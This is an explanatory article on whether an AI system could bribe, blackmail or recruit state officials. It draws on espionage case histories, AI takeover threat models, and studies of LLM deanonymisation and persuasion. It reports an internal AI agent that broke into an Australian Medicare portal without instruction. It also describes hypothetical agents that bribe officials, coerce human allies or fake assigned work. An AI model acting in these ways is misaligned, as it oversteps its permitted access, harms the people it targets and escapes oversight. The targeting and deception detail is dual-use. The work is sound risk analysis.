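# Bribery, blackmail and insider recruitment of state officials by an AI system

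## How officials are recruited, and what a digital actor is

Intelligence services and criminal groups have long gained power over states by winning the secret cooperation of people who work for them, such as a clerk with access to files, an officer who commands a unit, or an engineer who runs a control room. An insider is a person with legitimate access to a state body or a critical service. A recruiter seeks the insider's secret cooperation, and a handler then sets the tasks, checks the results and arranges payment. Historically, humans have filled both roles, and they could meet insiders in person, buy them dinner or hand them cash.

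A digital actor is an AI system that acts only through computers, networks and payments, with or without a human operator. AI systems can now hold long conversations, sift personal data, break into computers and move money, which raises the question of whether a digital actor could gain physical and political power through the people who run a state. People close to the intelligence world already discuss milder versions of this scenario. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, has a chapter on AI in the recruitment cycle and sections on persuasive dialogue and autonomous decision-making.

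### How a recruitment runs

Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a cycle of six steps. An officer spots people who could meet a need, then assesses whether they have the necessary access and what might motivate them. Next, the officer develops a relationship with the candidate, trying out small requests as it grows. The officer then makes the pitch, an open request for secret cooperation. Handling the recruit involves training, tasks and debriefings. In the last step, the officer passes the recruit on to a colleague or ends contact.

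A case from the 2000s illustrates nearly all of this. Katherine Herbig (2017) describes it in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC). Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese official, met Gregg Bergersen at a party in 2006. Bergersen was a Pentagon weapons analyst who had a Top Secret clearance, knew about arms sales to Taiwan and hoped to retire into a well-paid consulting job. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas, covered his gambling and raised the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm. He first asked for open reports, then for classified ones. A hidden FBI camera in a rental car recorded Kuo tucking a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. A courier carried material on to Beijing. The FBI arrested all three in February 2008, and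 Bergersen received a 57-month sentence.

Bergersen thought he was helping Taiwan. This was a false-flag recruitment, in which the recruiter misleads the recruit about whom they are working for. The lie makes the request easier to accept, because sharing a document with a friendly government feels less like treason than selling it to a rival. But recruits don't always believe it. Kuo told another source, James Fondren, the same story about Taiwan, and Herbig doubts that he believed it, since Fondren had already met Kuo's contact in China. A digital actor that passes itself off as a human would also be recruiting under a false flag, even if everything else it told the recruit was true.

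### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Recruiters usually sort motives under four headings, which American officers remember by the acronym MICE: money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, is the standard example of an official recruited with money. He walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to avoid bankruptcy, planning a single sale for $50,000, and Moscow eventually paid him an estimated $2.7 million. According to Burkett, money alone does not explain why one sale became nine years of spying. The KGB officer who received Ames paid him, made no threats and asked how the KGB could protect him if it didn't know who might expose him. Ames then wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

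Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years for ideological reasons. She took no salary from Cuba.

In the 1950s the KGB coerced John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, into spying. It photographed him with other men, when British law punished homosexual acts, and threatened him with the pictures. It also paid him, and it received naval secrets until his arrest in 1962. Burkett describes coerced recruits as angry, resentful and willing to do only enough to escape punishment, and CIA training discourages coercion.

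Ego covers pride, grievance and the wish to matter. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, enjoyed beating the system, according to Herbig, and he also grew attached to his handlers. "I hate silence," he wrote to them in March 2000, after a break in contact, in a letter he left at a drop site in a park. His attachment was intense and he expressed it in writing, which suggests that an official might also become attached to a handler without a body.

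The four MICE headings overlap. Ames later said that he had wanted the money because it showed he was not a failure, a motive that belongs under ego as much as under money. Burkett thinks MICE has outlived its usefulness for this reason. He argues that it names the weaknesses that make a person recruitable but misses the ordinary social pressures that keep them cooperating: a sense of obligation after a favour, liking for someone who seems similar, and the wish to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to. Even wartime American recruiters distrusted crude bribery, and their instructions ended "DO NOT TRY TO BUY PEOPLE".

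If Burkett is right, a digital actor with a lot of money would still lack much of what a good handler supplies. Experiments on persuasion and deception are needed to test whether text and voice can supply the rest. The historical record can at least show what resources human recruiters have had.

### The human baseline

Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who began espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015. It draws on court records, press reports and books, and splits the group into three periods by the year each person started.

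Across the three periods, 120 of the 207 people whose route Herbig could classify volunteered. Friends or relatives recruited another 30, and foreign intelligence services recruited the remaining 57, a little over a quarter. Only this last group fits the popular picture of an intelligence officer patiently recruiting a stranger.

Herbig's coders also judged each person's main motive. They used published sources, not interviews, and she calls the judgements subjective. Her category "divided loyalties" means commitment to another country or cause, which roughly corresponds to ideology. "Ingratiation" means spying to please a lover, friend, relative or handler.

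| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Coercion was the main motive for five of the 209 people, and all five began before 1980. It was a lesser motive for six more. Herbig attributes the decline to the loss of two threats. After the Iron Curtain fell, Soviet-bloc services could no longer threaten relatives trapped behind it, and growing acceptance of homosexuality removed the threat of exposing someone as gay. The low figure therefore partly reflects which threats were available to recruiters, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a constant of human nature.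 It would also be a mistake to assume that blackmail must work because it is common in films.

Payment was modest. Herbig has figures for 172 people, of whom 94 received nothing. Most of the 94 went unpaid for reasons other than a low asking price: 46 were in custody or otherwise stopped before they could deliver anything, and another 24 acted from conviction and asked for no money. Of the 78 who were paid, 60 received less than $100,000. Four received $1 million or more, and none of those four began spying after 1989. These sums are totals for a whole career of spying, so they don't show how much an official would want before agreeing to start.

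All of this comes from cases that became public. The database includes a few people who defected or died before trial, but nobody whose espionage stayed hidden, and Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more. This probably distorts the proportions. A volunteer who telephones an embassy under FBI surveillance is easier to find than someone whom a skilled officer has trained for years, so professional recruits may well be underrepresented. Successful blackmail could also be missing, since its victims have good reason to keep quiet. The database also leaves out approaches that officials turned down, so it can't show how often a recruiter, human or otherwise, succeeds, and "five out of 209" does not mean that coercion works 2% of the time.

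Even with those defects, the record suggests that an AI system would have some difficulty recruiting. Fifty-eight people began by contacting a foreign embassy. An AI system that works for a foreign state can rely on that state's embassies, but one that belongs to nobody has no embassy for volunteers to contact. Meeting in person also remained common. Among those who began after 1989, it still made up 57% of the known methods for passing information, although the information itself was by then often in electronic files. However, the data stop in 2015, and intelligence services have since moved a good deal of recruiting online.

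### Three kinds of digital actor

The phrase "AI recruiter" can describe three quite different situations, and much of the disagreement about the danger comes from running them together.

A directed tool is an AI system that a state or criminal group uses for its own recruiting. People choose the purpose and provide the money, and the software drafts messages, sorts data or keeps a conversation going. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, and an overstepping agent is one that goes beyond what its operator told it to do. For example, a company might tell an agent to obtain a building permit and later discover that it had offered the planning officer a bribe. An unowned system has no operator. Nobody assigns its work, and nobody who could switch it off controls the computers it runs on.

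States and criminals use directed tools. AI agents have also overstepped their instructions, in tests and on real computer networks, but no publicly known case involves an agent recruiting a state official. There is no public record of an unowned system sustaining itself for any length of time, let alone building a network of human helpers.

How far the human record applies depends on the kind of digital actor. A directed tool mostly makes an existing intelligence service faster or cheaper, so the old patterns should carry over. Volunteers still turn up, and a government still stands behind the promises made to them. That backing matters a lot to recruits. The CIA and MI6 promised the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who spied for them, that they would take care of him if he settled in the West. An unowned system could send money, but it could not issue a passport or get a family across a border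 unless it first recruited someone who could. It would therefore have to lie about its protection or find people who did not need any.

### Can persuasion replace a body?

The best-known argument that AIs wouldn't need bodies to bring down civilisation comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asks readers to imagine a vast, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet alone. Most people would find that alarming, he reasons, so a large population of bodiless AIs should alarm them too. For physical tasks, the AIs could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. Those allies could rent property and servers in their own names, giving the AIs a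 base that authorities would struggle to recognise. The AIs might also use threats to win over political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs.

Karnofsky assumes that the first AI able to do the work of a human at a remote computer arrives around 2036. He estimates that the computing power used to create it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Both figures rest on assumptions about the cost of training and running such systems. If they are roughly right, the copies would remove a bottleneck that every intelligence service has faced, which is the large amount of labour needed to handle people. Burkett notes that for each hour on the street, an officer spends many more writing up the last meeting and preparing for the next.

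Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly treats money, human labour and political influence as resources that an AI with harmful goals could acquire. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs are hostile and coordinate with one another, then asks whether they could win, so his post offers no evidence that any system would try.

Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that intelligence helps, but nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of these. Few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers, so the system would depend on human workers to keep running. In a reply to readers that appears from its wording to be his, he assumes the AI has a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million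 workers, and asks what it would do next. He argues that a large factory would need a permit, and local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. Building on a remote island would first require a port and an airport. Scattered workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

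This argument seems right about building an army from nothing, but it is weaker against using one that already exists. A state already has the soldiers, power stations and permits, so a recruiter who wins over the right official need not build anything. Fewer people must also know about the plan, which considerably lowers the chance of exposure. Suppose each person approached has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23% for five officials and 92% for fifty factory workers. The 5% is an assumed number, and real colleagues talk to each other, but the comparison shows why the risk of exposure depends so much on how many insiders an act requires.

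Power exercised through recruited officials tends not to last. In Herbig's data, 92 of the 209 people either never passed anything or lasted less than a year, and only 56 kept going for five years or more. Nearly all of them were supplying information, which can go on unnoticed for years, whereas an order to move troops or cut power to a city is visible at once and needs other people to carry it out. The espionage record is therefore decent evidence that outsiders can use money or charm to get secrets from a state, but much weaker evidence that they could run a state that way.

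Some of Lee's readers answered that the AI would not need to win anyone over. One commenter on Understanding AI pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers already follow the computer's instructions on what to pick and pack, so an AI that took over the system could ship goods anywhere without the workers suspecting anything. They would be doing their normal jobs with a machine their employer told them to trust, without having agreed to keep a secret or accepted a hidden task.

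An AI can also act as the insider itself, which is a separate problem from an AI recruiting a human. A ministry might give an AI system an account, a mailbox and the authority to draft orders, and the system might misuse them without approaching anyone. Karnofsky's post describes both human allies who rent servers and AIs that fake their assigned work on a company's own machines. The two problems need different defences. Checking an official's debts or teaching staff to report odd approaches does nothing about software that already has access. Restrictions on the ministry's AI, in turn, will not stop an outside system from writing to a colonel at home.

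## Finding officials with useful access and a weakness

Before approaching an official, a recruiter needs to know whether the person can reach the relevant documents, system or unit, whether something in their life might make an offer attractive, and how to contact them. Some of this is easier to learn from data than the rest. Bank records would have shown that Ames was close to bankruptcy in 1985, but they would have revealed little about Montes, who spied out of conviction. Bergersen hoped for a well-paid consulting job, which a person is less likely to record on a form than to mention in conversation.

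### Stolen personnel files

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran background investigations for the federal government, disclosed that intruders had copied its files. They took 4.2 million personnel records, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), as well as records from background investigations. OPM (2015) concluded that the theft of the investigation records exposed the Social Security numbers and other sensitive details of 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for an investigation and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. About 3.6 million people appeared in both sets of records, so the total affected was 22.1 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

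The intruders seem to have wanted the investigation files in particular. According to the committee's account, as summarised by the security news site Dark Reading, OPM caught one intruder searching for security-clearance data and expelled it in May 2014, but missed another, which copied the background files by early August and fingerprint data the following March. SecurityWeek (2016) reported that the attackers took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people and were widely believed to be based in China. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reported that the first traces of intrusion dated from 2012 and that OPM had logged too little activity for anyone ever to know exactly which documents left its network.

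The stolen background-investigation files held more than an ordinary personnel record, which gives a person's job and perhaps their salary. Investigators looked for reasons the government might distrust an applicant, so the files covered where people had lived and worked, their families, and some of their financial and mental-health history. Part of this came from interviews with people who knew the applicants, and part from the applicants themselves, who had good reason to answer truthfully because they could lose the job for lying. A recruiter could therefore learn from one file that someone had sought trusted work, that they had once been in financial trouble, and who shared their home. James Comey, then director of the FBI, called the haul a "treasure trove" (Associated Press, 2015).

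The files were an imperfect recruiting list because they included people who never got the job or had since left it, and they described debts and illnesses only as they stood when the applicant filled in the form. Blackmail is also less effective when the employer already has the secret on file. OPM said in July 2015 that it had no information suggesting misuse of the data, but it had discovered the larger theft only weeks earlier. A foreign service that used the files well would also leave few public signs.

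Human hackers are suspected in the OPM case, but in June 2026 an AI agent broke into a state server without anyone telling it to. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later told the Australian authorities by email that the model had found a way to make the server run its commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized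 access to Australian health portal*, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the portal held aggregated statistics.

Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it on 10 September, twelve weeks later. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The incident is good evidence that an AI agent can get past a government's access controls, and that the government may not notice. It is not evidence about recruitment, since the agent was looking for health statistics and contacted no official. It also does not show that the agent could have opened a personnel database, which may be better protected than a public reporting page.

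### Data that companies sell and people publish

A recruiter without stolen files could buy commercial data instead. Phone location records can show where someone works and sleeps, and marketing files can hold a home address, a date of birth and a purchase history. Removing the names offers limited protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two older findings: that four points of time and place are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset, and that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Singling out a record means that no other record fits the same details, but someone must still use another source to connect it to a name. Neither finding tests whether a purchase history can predict who would accept a bribe.

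People publish their employer, job title and career under their own names on professional profiles, and LinkedIn profiles are public by default. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) tested how much a system built on language models could learn from real participants' public social-media data. The system scored 97.3% at extracting stated facts, on a measure that combines completeness with correctness, and its inferences about unstated facts averaged 4.73 out of 5. It also predicted better than chance how each participant would rank several personalised approaches. That is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring a weakness, but ranking an approach as appealing is very different from breaking the law because of it.

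### Inferring private facts from text

Officials also write online, sometimes under a pseudonym, and their posts can reveal facts they never state. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models to infer eight attributes from the comments of 520 public Reddit profiles: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. In one example, a writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4, the strongest of the models, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

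GPT-4's first guess about a commenter's personal details was right 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 71.6% for occupation and 62.5% for income. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers. After a commercial anonymiser removed every place name it detected in the comments, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly roughly 55% of the time.

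These scores measure only how often the model agreed with the researchers' own judgements from reading the profiles, which nobody checked with the people concerned. The main results also covered only the 1,066 labels about which the human labellers felt reasonably sure, or about two of the eight attributes per person. Just 40 of those labels were for income. Most of these people had written nothing from which a careful human reader could work out what they earned, and the experiment did not test whether a model could. Debt, which matters more to a recruiter than income, was not among the eight attributes.

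Newer tests report similar accuracy. *GraphProfiler* (2026) scored 86.7% on SynthPAI, a synthetic benchmark with eight attributes, and 84.6% on another dataset, PANDORA. Its main advance is citing the posts behind more than 98% of its guesses, so an analyst can check the guesses and a worried user can delete the revealing posts. The tests differ too much for the scores to show how far models have improved since 2023. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek were worse at guessing occupation from 50 tweets when the job categories were finer. A recruiter would need that finer detail, because knowing that someone works in government is of little use without knowing which office.

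Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steers a friendly conversation towards the user's home, age and sex. Its guesses were right 59.2% of the time, but GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so the result is weak evidence of how wary a real official would be.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A recruiter can do little with an inferred income or location without knowing whose it is. In 2026 several researchers tested whether AI agents with web search could find the name. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used transcripts of interviews with scientists about their work, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Li linked six of 24 transcripts to specific publications, which in some cases identified the scientist.

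Lermen and colleagues then ran a larger test on Hacker News, a technology forum. They collected 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to work out who the users were. It correctly identified 226 of them, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers also tried the reverse, which is closer to the position of a recruiter who already has an official in mind. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, their system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the matching one. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. The researchers warn that their subjects are easier to identify than most people, because anyone who links a forum account to a professional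 profile is making little effort to stay anonymous.

In *AgentDoxx*, the most recent test, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had disclosed their identities on Reddit, then had 15 model configurations try to name those people. The best five correctly named 47.0% to 48.3% of them. Three models whose weights anyone can download named between 15% and 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. An AI company's restrictions on its own service would not stop someone from using a downloaded model this way. For six configurations, 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence were correct.

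Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found matches they could verify for only 43, or 3.4%. The real interviews have no answer key, so the true figure could be higher, but the gap between 48% and 3.4% suggests that success depends heavily on how much a person has put online. In the synthetic test, the systems usually named the right person once that person appeared in a search result, and most failures happened because the person never appeared. An intelligence officer with almost no public profile should be much harder to identify than a forum regular with a personal website, but a junior official at a water utility may not have limited what they put online.

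### Why most people on the list would refuse

Suppose a recruiter has all of this data and a classifier, a program that sorts people into likely and unlikely prospects. Suppose also that a state employs 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 would accept an approach, and that the classifier finds 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people who would accept and 9,990 who would not, so only 8.3% of the 10,890 people on the list would say yes.

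The cause is the low base rate, where the base rate is the share *b* of the population that has the trait the classifier is looking for. If the classifier finds a fraction *s* of the people who have the trait and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of flagged people who really have it is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is one in a thousand, wrong flags far outnumber correct ones unless *f* is tiny. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

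| Assumed case | People flagged | Would accept | Share of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% |
| Finds 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,990 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,899 | 900 | 47.4% |
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 1%, but only 100 would accept | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |

Finding every willing official barely improves the list. Wrongly flagging a tenth as many loyal officials improves it a great deal, but more data may not achieve that, because many officials who would refuse also have debts, grievances and failing marriages. Whether someone accepts also depends partly on the offer and on how their week has gone, which no database contains. There are also few known cases to learn from. Herbig found 209 American cases in nearly seventy years, and her study left out the people who refused.

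Defenders who search for disloyal staff face the same base-rate problem. *Facade* (2024), which describes a system for detecting insider threats, notes that a program trained on past cases can only recognise patterns it has seen, but insider attacks are rare and novel. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that machine learning had barely lowered false-alarm rates in detecting computer intrusions. Overall accuracy scores can hide a high false-alarm rate. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test on synthetic company records, two language models had identical overall scores, but one flagged 2.1% of innocent staff and the other 81.3%.

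Lermen and colleagues report a more hopeful result for the searcher. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of true matches, and 90% of its answers would be correct. In a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine, so to reach that accuracy it could make only one false match among the other 999,900. The researchers tested it on 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to establish an error rate of one in a million, and they acknowledge that their estimates vary widely when matches are this rare. Matching is also the easier problem, because two accounts either belong to the same person or they don't, and the text may contain the evidence.

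The list can be useful even if 92% of the officials on it are unwilling. Only about one in a thousand officials picked at random would be willing, and the assumed classifier improves those odds about eightyfold. A human officer who spends months on each candidate could not work through 10,890 names. An AI system that can hold thousands of conversations at once might contact all of them and drop those who show no interest, but this would give nearly 10,000 loyal people something to report. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, researching everyone on the list would cost only about $11,000 to $44,000.

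Cheap labour helps most when almost any official will do. Suppose the recruiter needs one of the 200 people who can open a particular system, and each has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting as any other official. The chance that at least one of them would accept is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, none of them would accept, and better data would not help the recruiter.

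## Making contact under a false identity

Few people would answer a message from a foreign intelligence service, so recruiters usually pose as someone else and need a plausible reason to get in touch. Kuo met Bergersen at a party. Embassy receptions and conferences also let a stranger start a conversation without seeming odd. Job sites and professional networks now serve the same purpose online, because strangers routinely write to each other there about work, and an intelligence officer can do so from another continent.

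### Fake consulting firms

The usual cover in recent official warnings is a consulting firm. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in 2024 that China and other adversaries were posing as consultancies, headhunters and think tanks on networking sites, according to ClearanceJobs' *Cleared and Looking for a Job* (2026). The US Army also warned its soldiers and civilian staff about fake recruiters who offered suspiciously high pay.

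The fullest public description of the method is *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a June 2026 bulletin from the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It attributes the method to China's military intelligence services. A firm that claims to be based outside China advertises for a defence or foreign-policy analyst. The recruiters rank applicants by how likely they are to have access to sensitive information, and hold any interviews online. The applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as China's relations with another country. The recruiters then say the client needs more privileged information for the next report, and usually move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. The applicant earns from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and can earn more for more sensitive material.

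Each request is only a little more serious than the one before, which fits Burkett's point that people like to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to. Someone who has written three paid reports for a client will find it awkward to treat the fourth request as espionage. New Zealand's security service says in its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* that by the time such people realise who they are dealing with, they have often shared things they otherwise would not have.

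Recruiters used to write to their targets directly, but they increasingly post adverts and wait for applicants, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. This partly solves the base-rate problem, because people who want extra money identify themselves by applying. Applicants have agreed only to freelance writing, though, and many would presumably still refuse to sell a secret.

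Adverts would also help a digital actor that belongs to no state, because it has no embassy for volunteers to contact but could put up a website and post a job.

Such a firm seems easy to set up. In June 2026 US authorities seized the web addresses of 13 supposed consultancies. The Justice Department said their operators had begun creating the sites in November 2023, using false names, the stolen identities of real people and AI-generated photographs. They also had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements, which made the firms look respectable and may have given recruits a reason not to mention the work to colleagues. These are allegations from an affidavit, and the operators deny that any foreign government was involved. China's foreign ministry called the Five Eyes accusations fabricated.

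Some false identities are easy to see through. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes approaches to ICIJ's own reporters. A "William Harrison" from a Singapore firm offered $300 per article plus bonuses, without naming a topic. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong phone number and a different, Chinese name. Investigative reporters are more likely than most people to notice that, and these reporters had reason to be suspicious because they had just published a long investigation into Beijing's treatment of its critics abroad.

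### The case of Korbein Schultz

Korbein Schultz was a US Army intelligence analyst at Fort Campbell with a Top Secret clearance. His buyer found him through an online freelance platform and posed as a client from a geopolitical consulting firm. The buyer first asked for analyses of military questions, then for more sensitive documents.

US soldier Korbein Schultz supplied at least 92 documents, according to the South China Morning Post's *US soldier Korbein Schultz jailed for selling defence secrets to China*. Some dealt with Chinese military tactics, others with American exercises and forces in South Korea and the Philippines. WLS-AM's *Fmr. Intel Analyst Gets 7 Years for Selling Secrets to China* (2025) reported that he also passed on information about intercontinental missiles, the F-22A fighter and plans for countering large drone attacks. A Hong Kong resident was the go-between, according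 to The New Arab's *US soldier jailed for selling defense secrets to China*.

He received about $42,000, or roughly $450 per document. He was arrested in March 2024 and pleaded guilty that August to charges including conspiracy, illegal exports and taking bribes. In April 2025 a court sentenced him to 84 months in prison.

The false identity seems to have mattered mainly at the beginning, when the consulting firm gave Schultz a comfortable reason to reply to a stranger. After that, he apparently continued for the money. According to the Justice Department, he believed that the buyer was connected to the Chinese government, so he was not one of the unwitting writers whom New Zealand's service describes.

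The case shows that an online approach under commercial cover can end with a cleared soldier selling military documents, though nothing public suggests that the buyer used AI. The case doesn't show how often such approaches succeed, because nobody has published how many other analysts the buyer contacted.

### Warnings from MI5 and the FBI

In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, sent an espionage alert to Parliament. Lindsay Hoyle, the Speaker of the House of Commons, told members that people working for China's Ministry of State Security were using LinkedIn "to conduct outreach at scale" (SecurityWeek). The alert named two profiles, Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said recruiters had also approached economists, think-tank consultants and government officials (PBS News, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*).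 The Chinese embassy called the allegations slander.

One of the people approached was James Price, a former adviser to Conservative ministers. According to Firstpost, Qiu offered him part-time work as a "think tank expert", apparently for a Chinese battery company, in a message that began "Hi James, Glad to friend you". MI5 believed that Qiu and Shen were real headhunters working for Chinese intelligence, according to The Nightly's *UK spy agency MI5 warns MPs over Chinese recruitment ‘headhunters’ using LinkedIn*. If so, the deception was about who the client was, and a background check on the headhunter might have found nothing wrong.

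Foreign intelligence services now use AI-generated personas and online consulting companies to recruit insiders, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary on Mondaq of a video interview with Roman Rozhavsky, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, which the FBI (2026) released in March. He said that they first ask for harmless research papers and later for classified or proprietary information. Steptoe adds that the messages are often in flawless English, so employees can no longer rely on bad grammar as a warning.

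AI can also imitate someone the target already trusts. *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) reports a December 2025 FBI warning that impostors had posed as senior US officials since 2023, using AI-generated voice messages and texts. The impostors wrote to officials' relatives and acquaintances, among others, and moved them to an encrypted app, where they discussed policy, proposed meetings with important people or asked for documents and money. The FBI (2025) advised families to agree on a secret word to identify each other.

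In all of these cases, people directed the AI and used it to supply a face, a voice or better prose. The FBI has not said how many of the personas succeeded, or whether they did better than a human with a stolen photograph. AI may have mostly made an old method cheaper.

### How well AI persuades

Recruitment also requires conversation, and the evidence on that is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

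The researchers tried hard to find humans who could persuade people better than the AI systems. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, let them choose the topics, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in all three groups could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted opinion on average, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

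| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Forty-three debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The shift they produced rose to 9.7 points, but this increase was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI systems' shift was still 4.1 points larger.

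The AI systems' lead in persuasion came from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and their factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, more claims meant more persuasion, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing which partners had made things up.

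This creates a problem for an AI recruiter that wants to pass as human. A supposed consultant who answers every chat message instantly with 300 words will soon look like a machine, and participants rated the slower version as more human. These figures suggest that an AI system that slowed down to protect its cover would be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater. It might keep its full advantage by email, where a long message that arrives after an hour looks normal. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it can't show whether long but slow messages would preserve that advantage.

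Changing someone's opinion is easier than changing their behaviour, so the fourth experiment involved real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

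The donation result is the closest of the four to recruitment, but it is weak evidence that an AI system could induce an official to commit a crime. The participants gave part of a bonus they had just received to a well-known charity, and nobody would have thought worse of them for it. An official who sells a document risks going to prison and losing their career and their friends' trust. The participants had also signed up for a paid study, so they had already agreed to talk to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as low-stakes and say that larger decisions may turn out differently.

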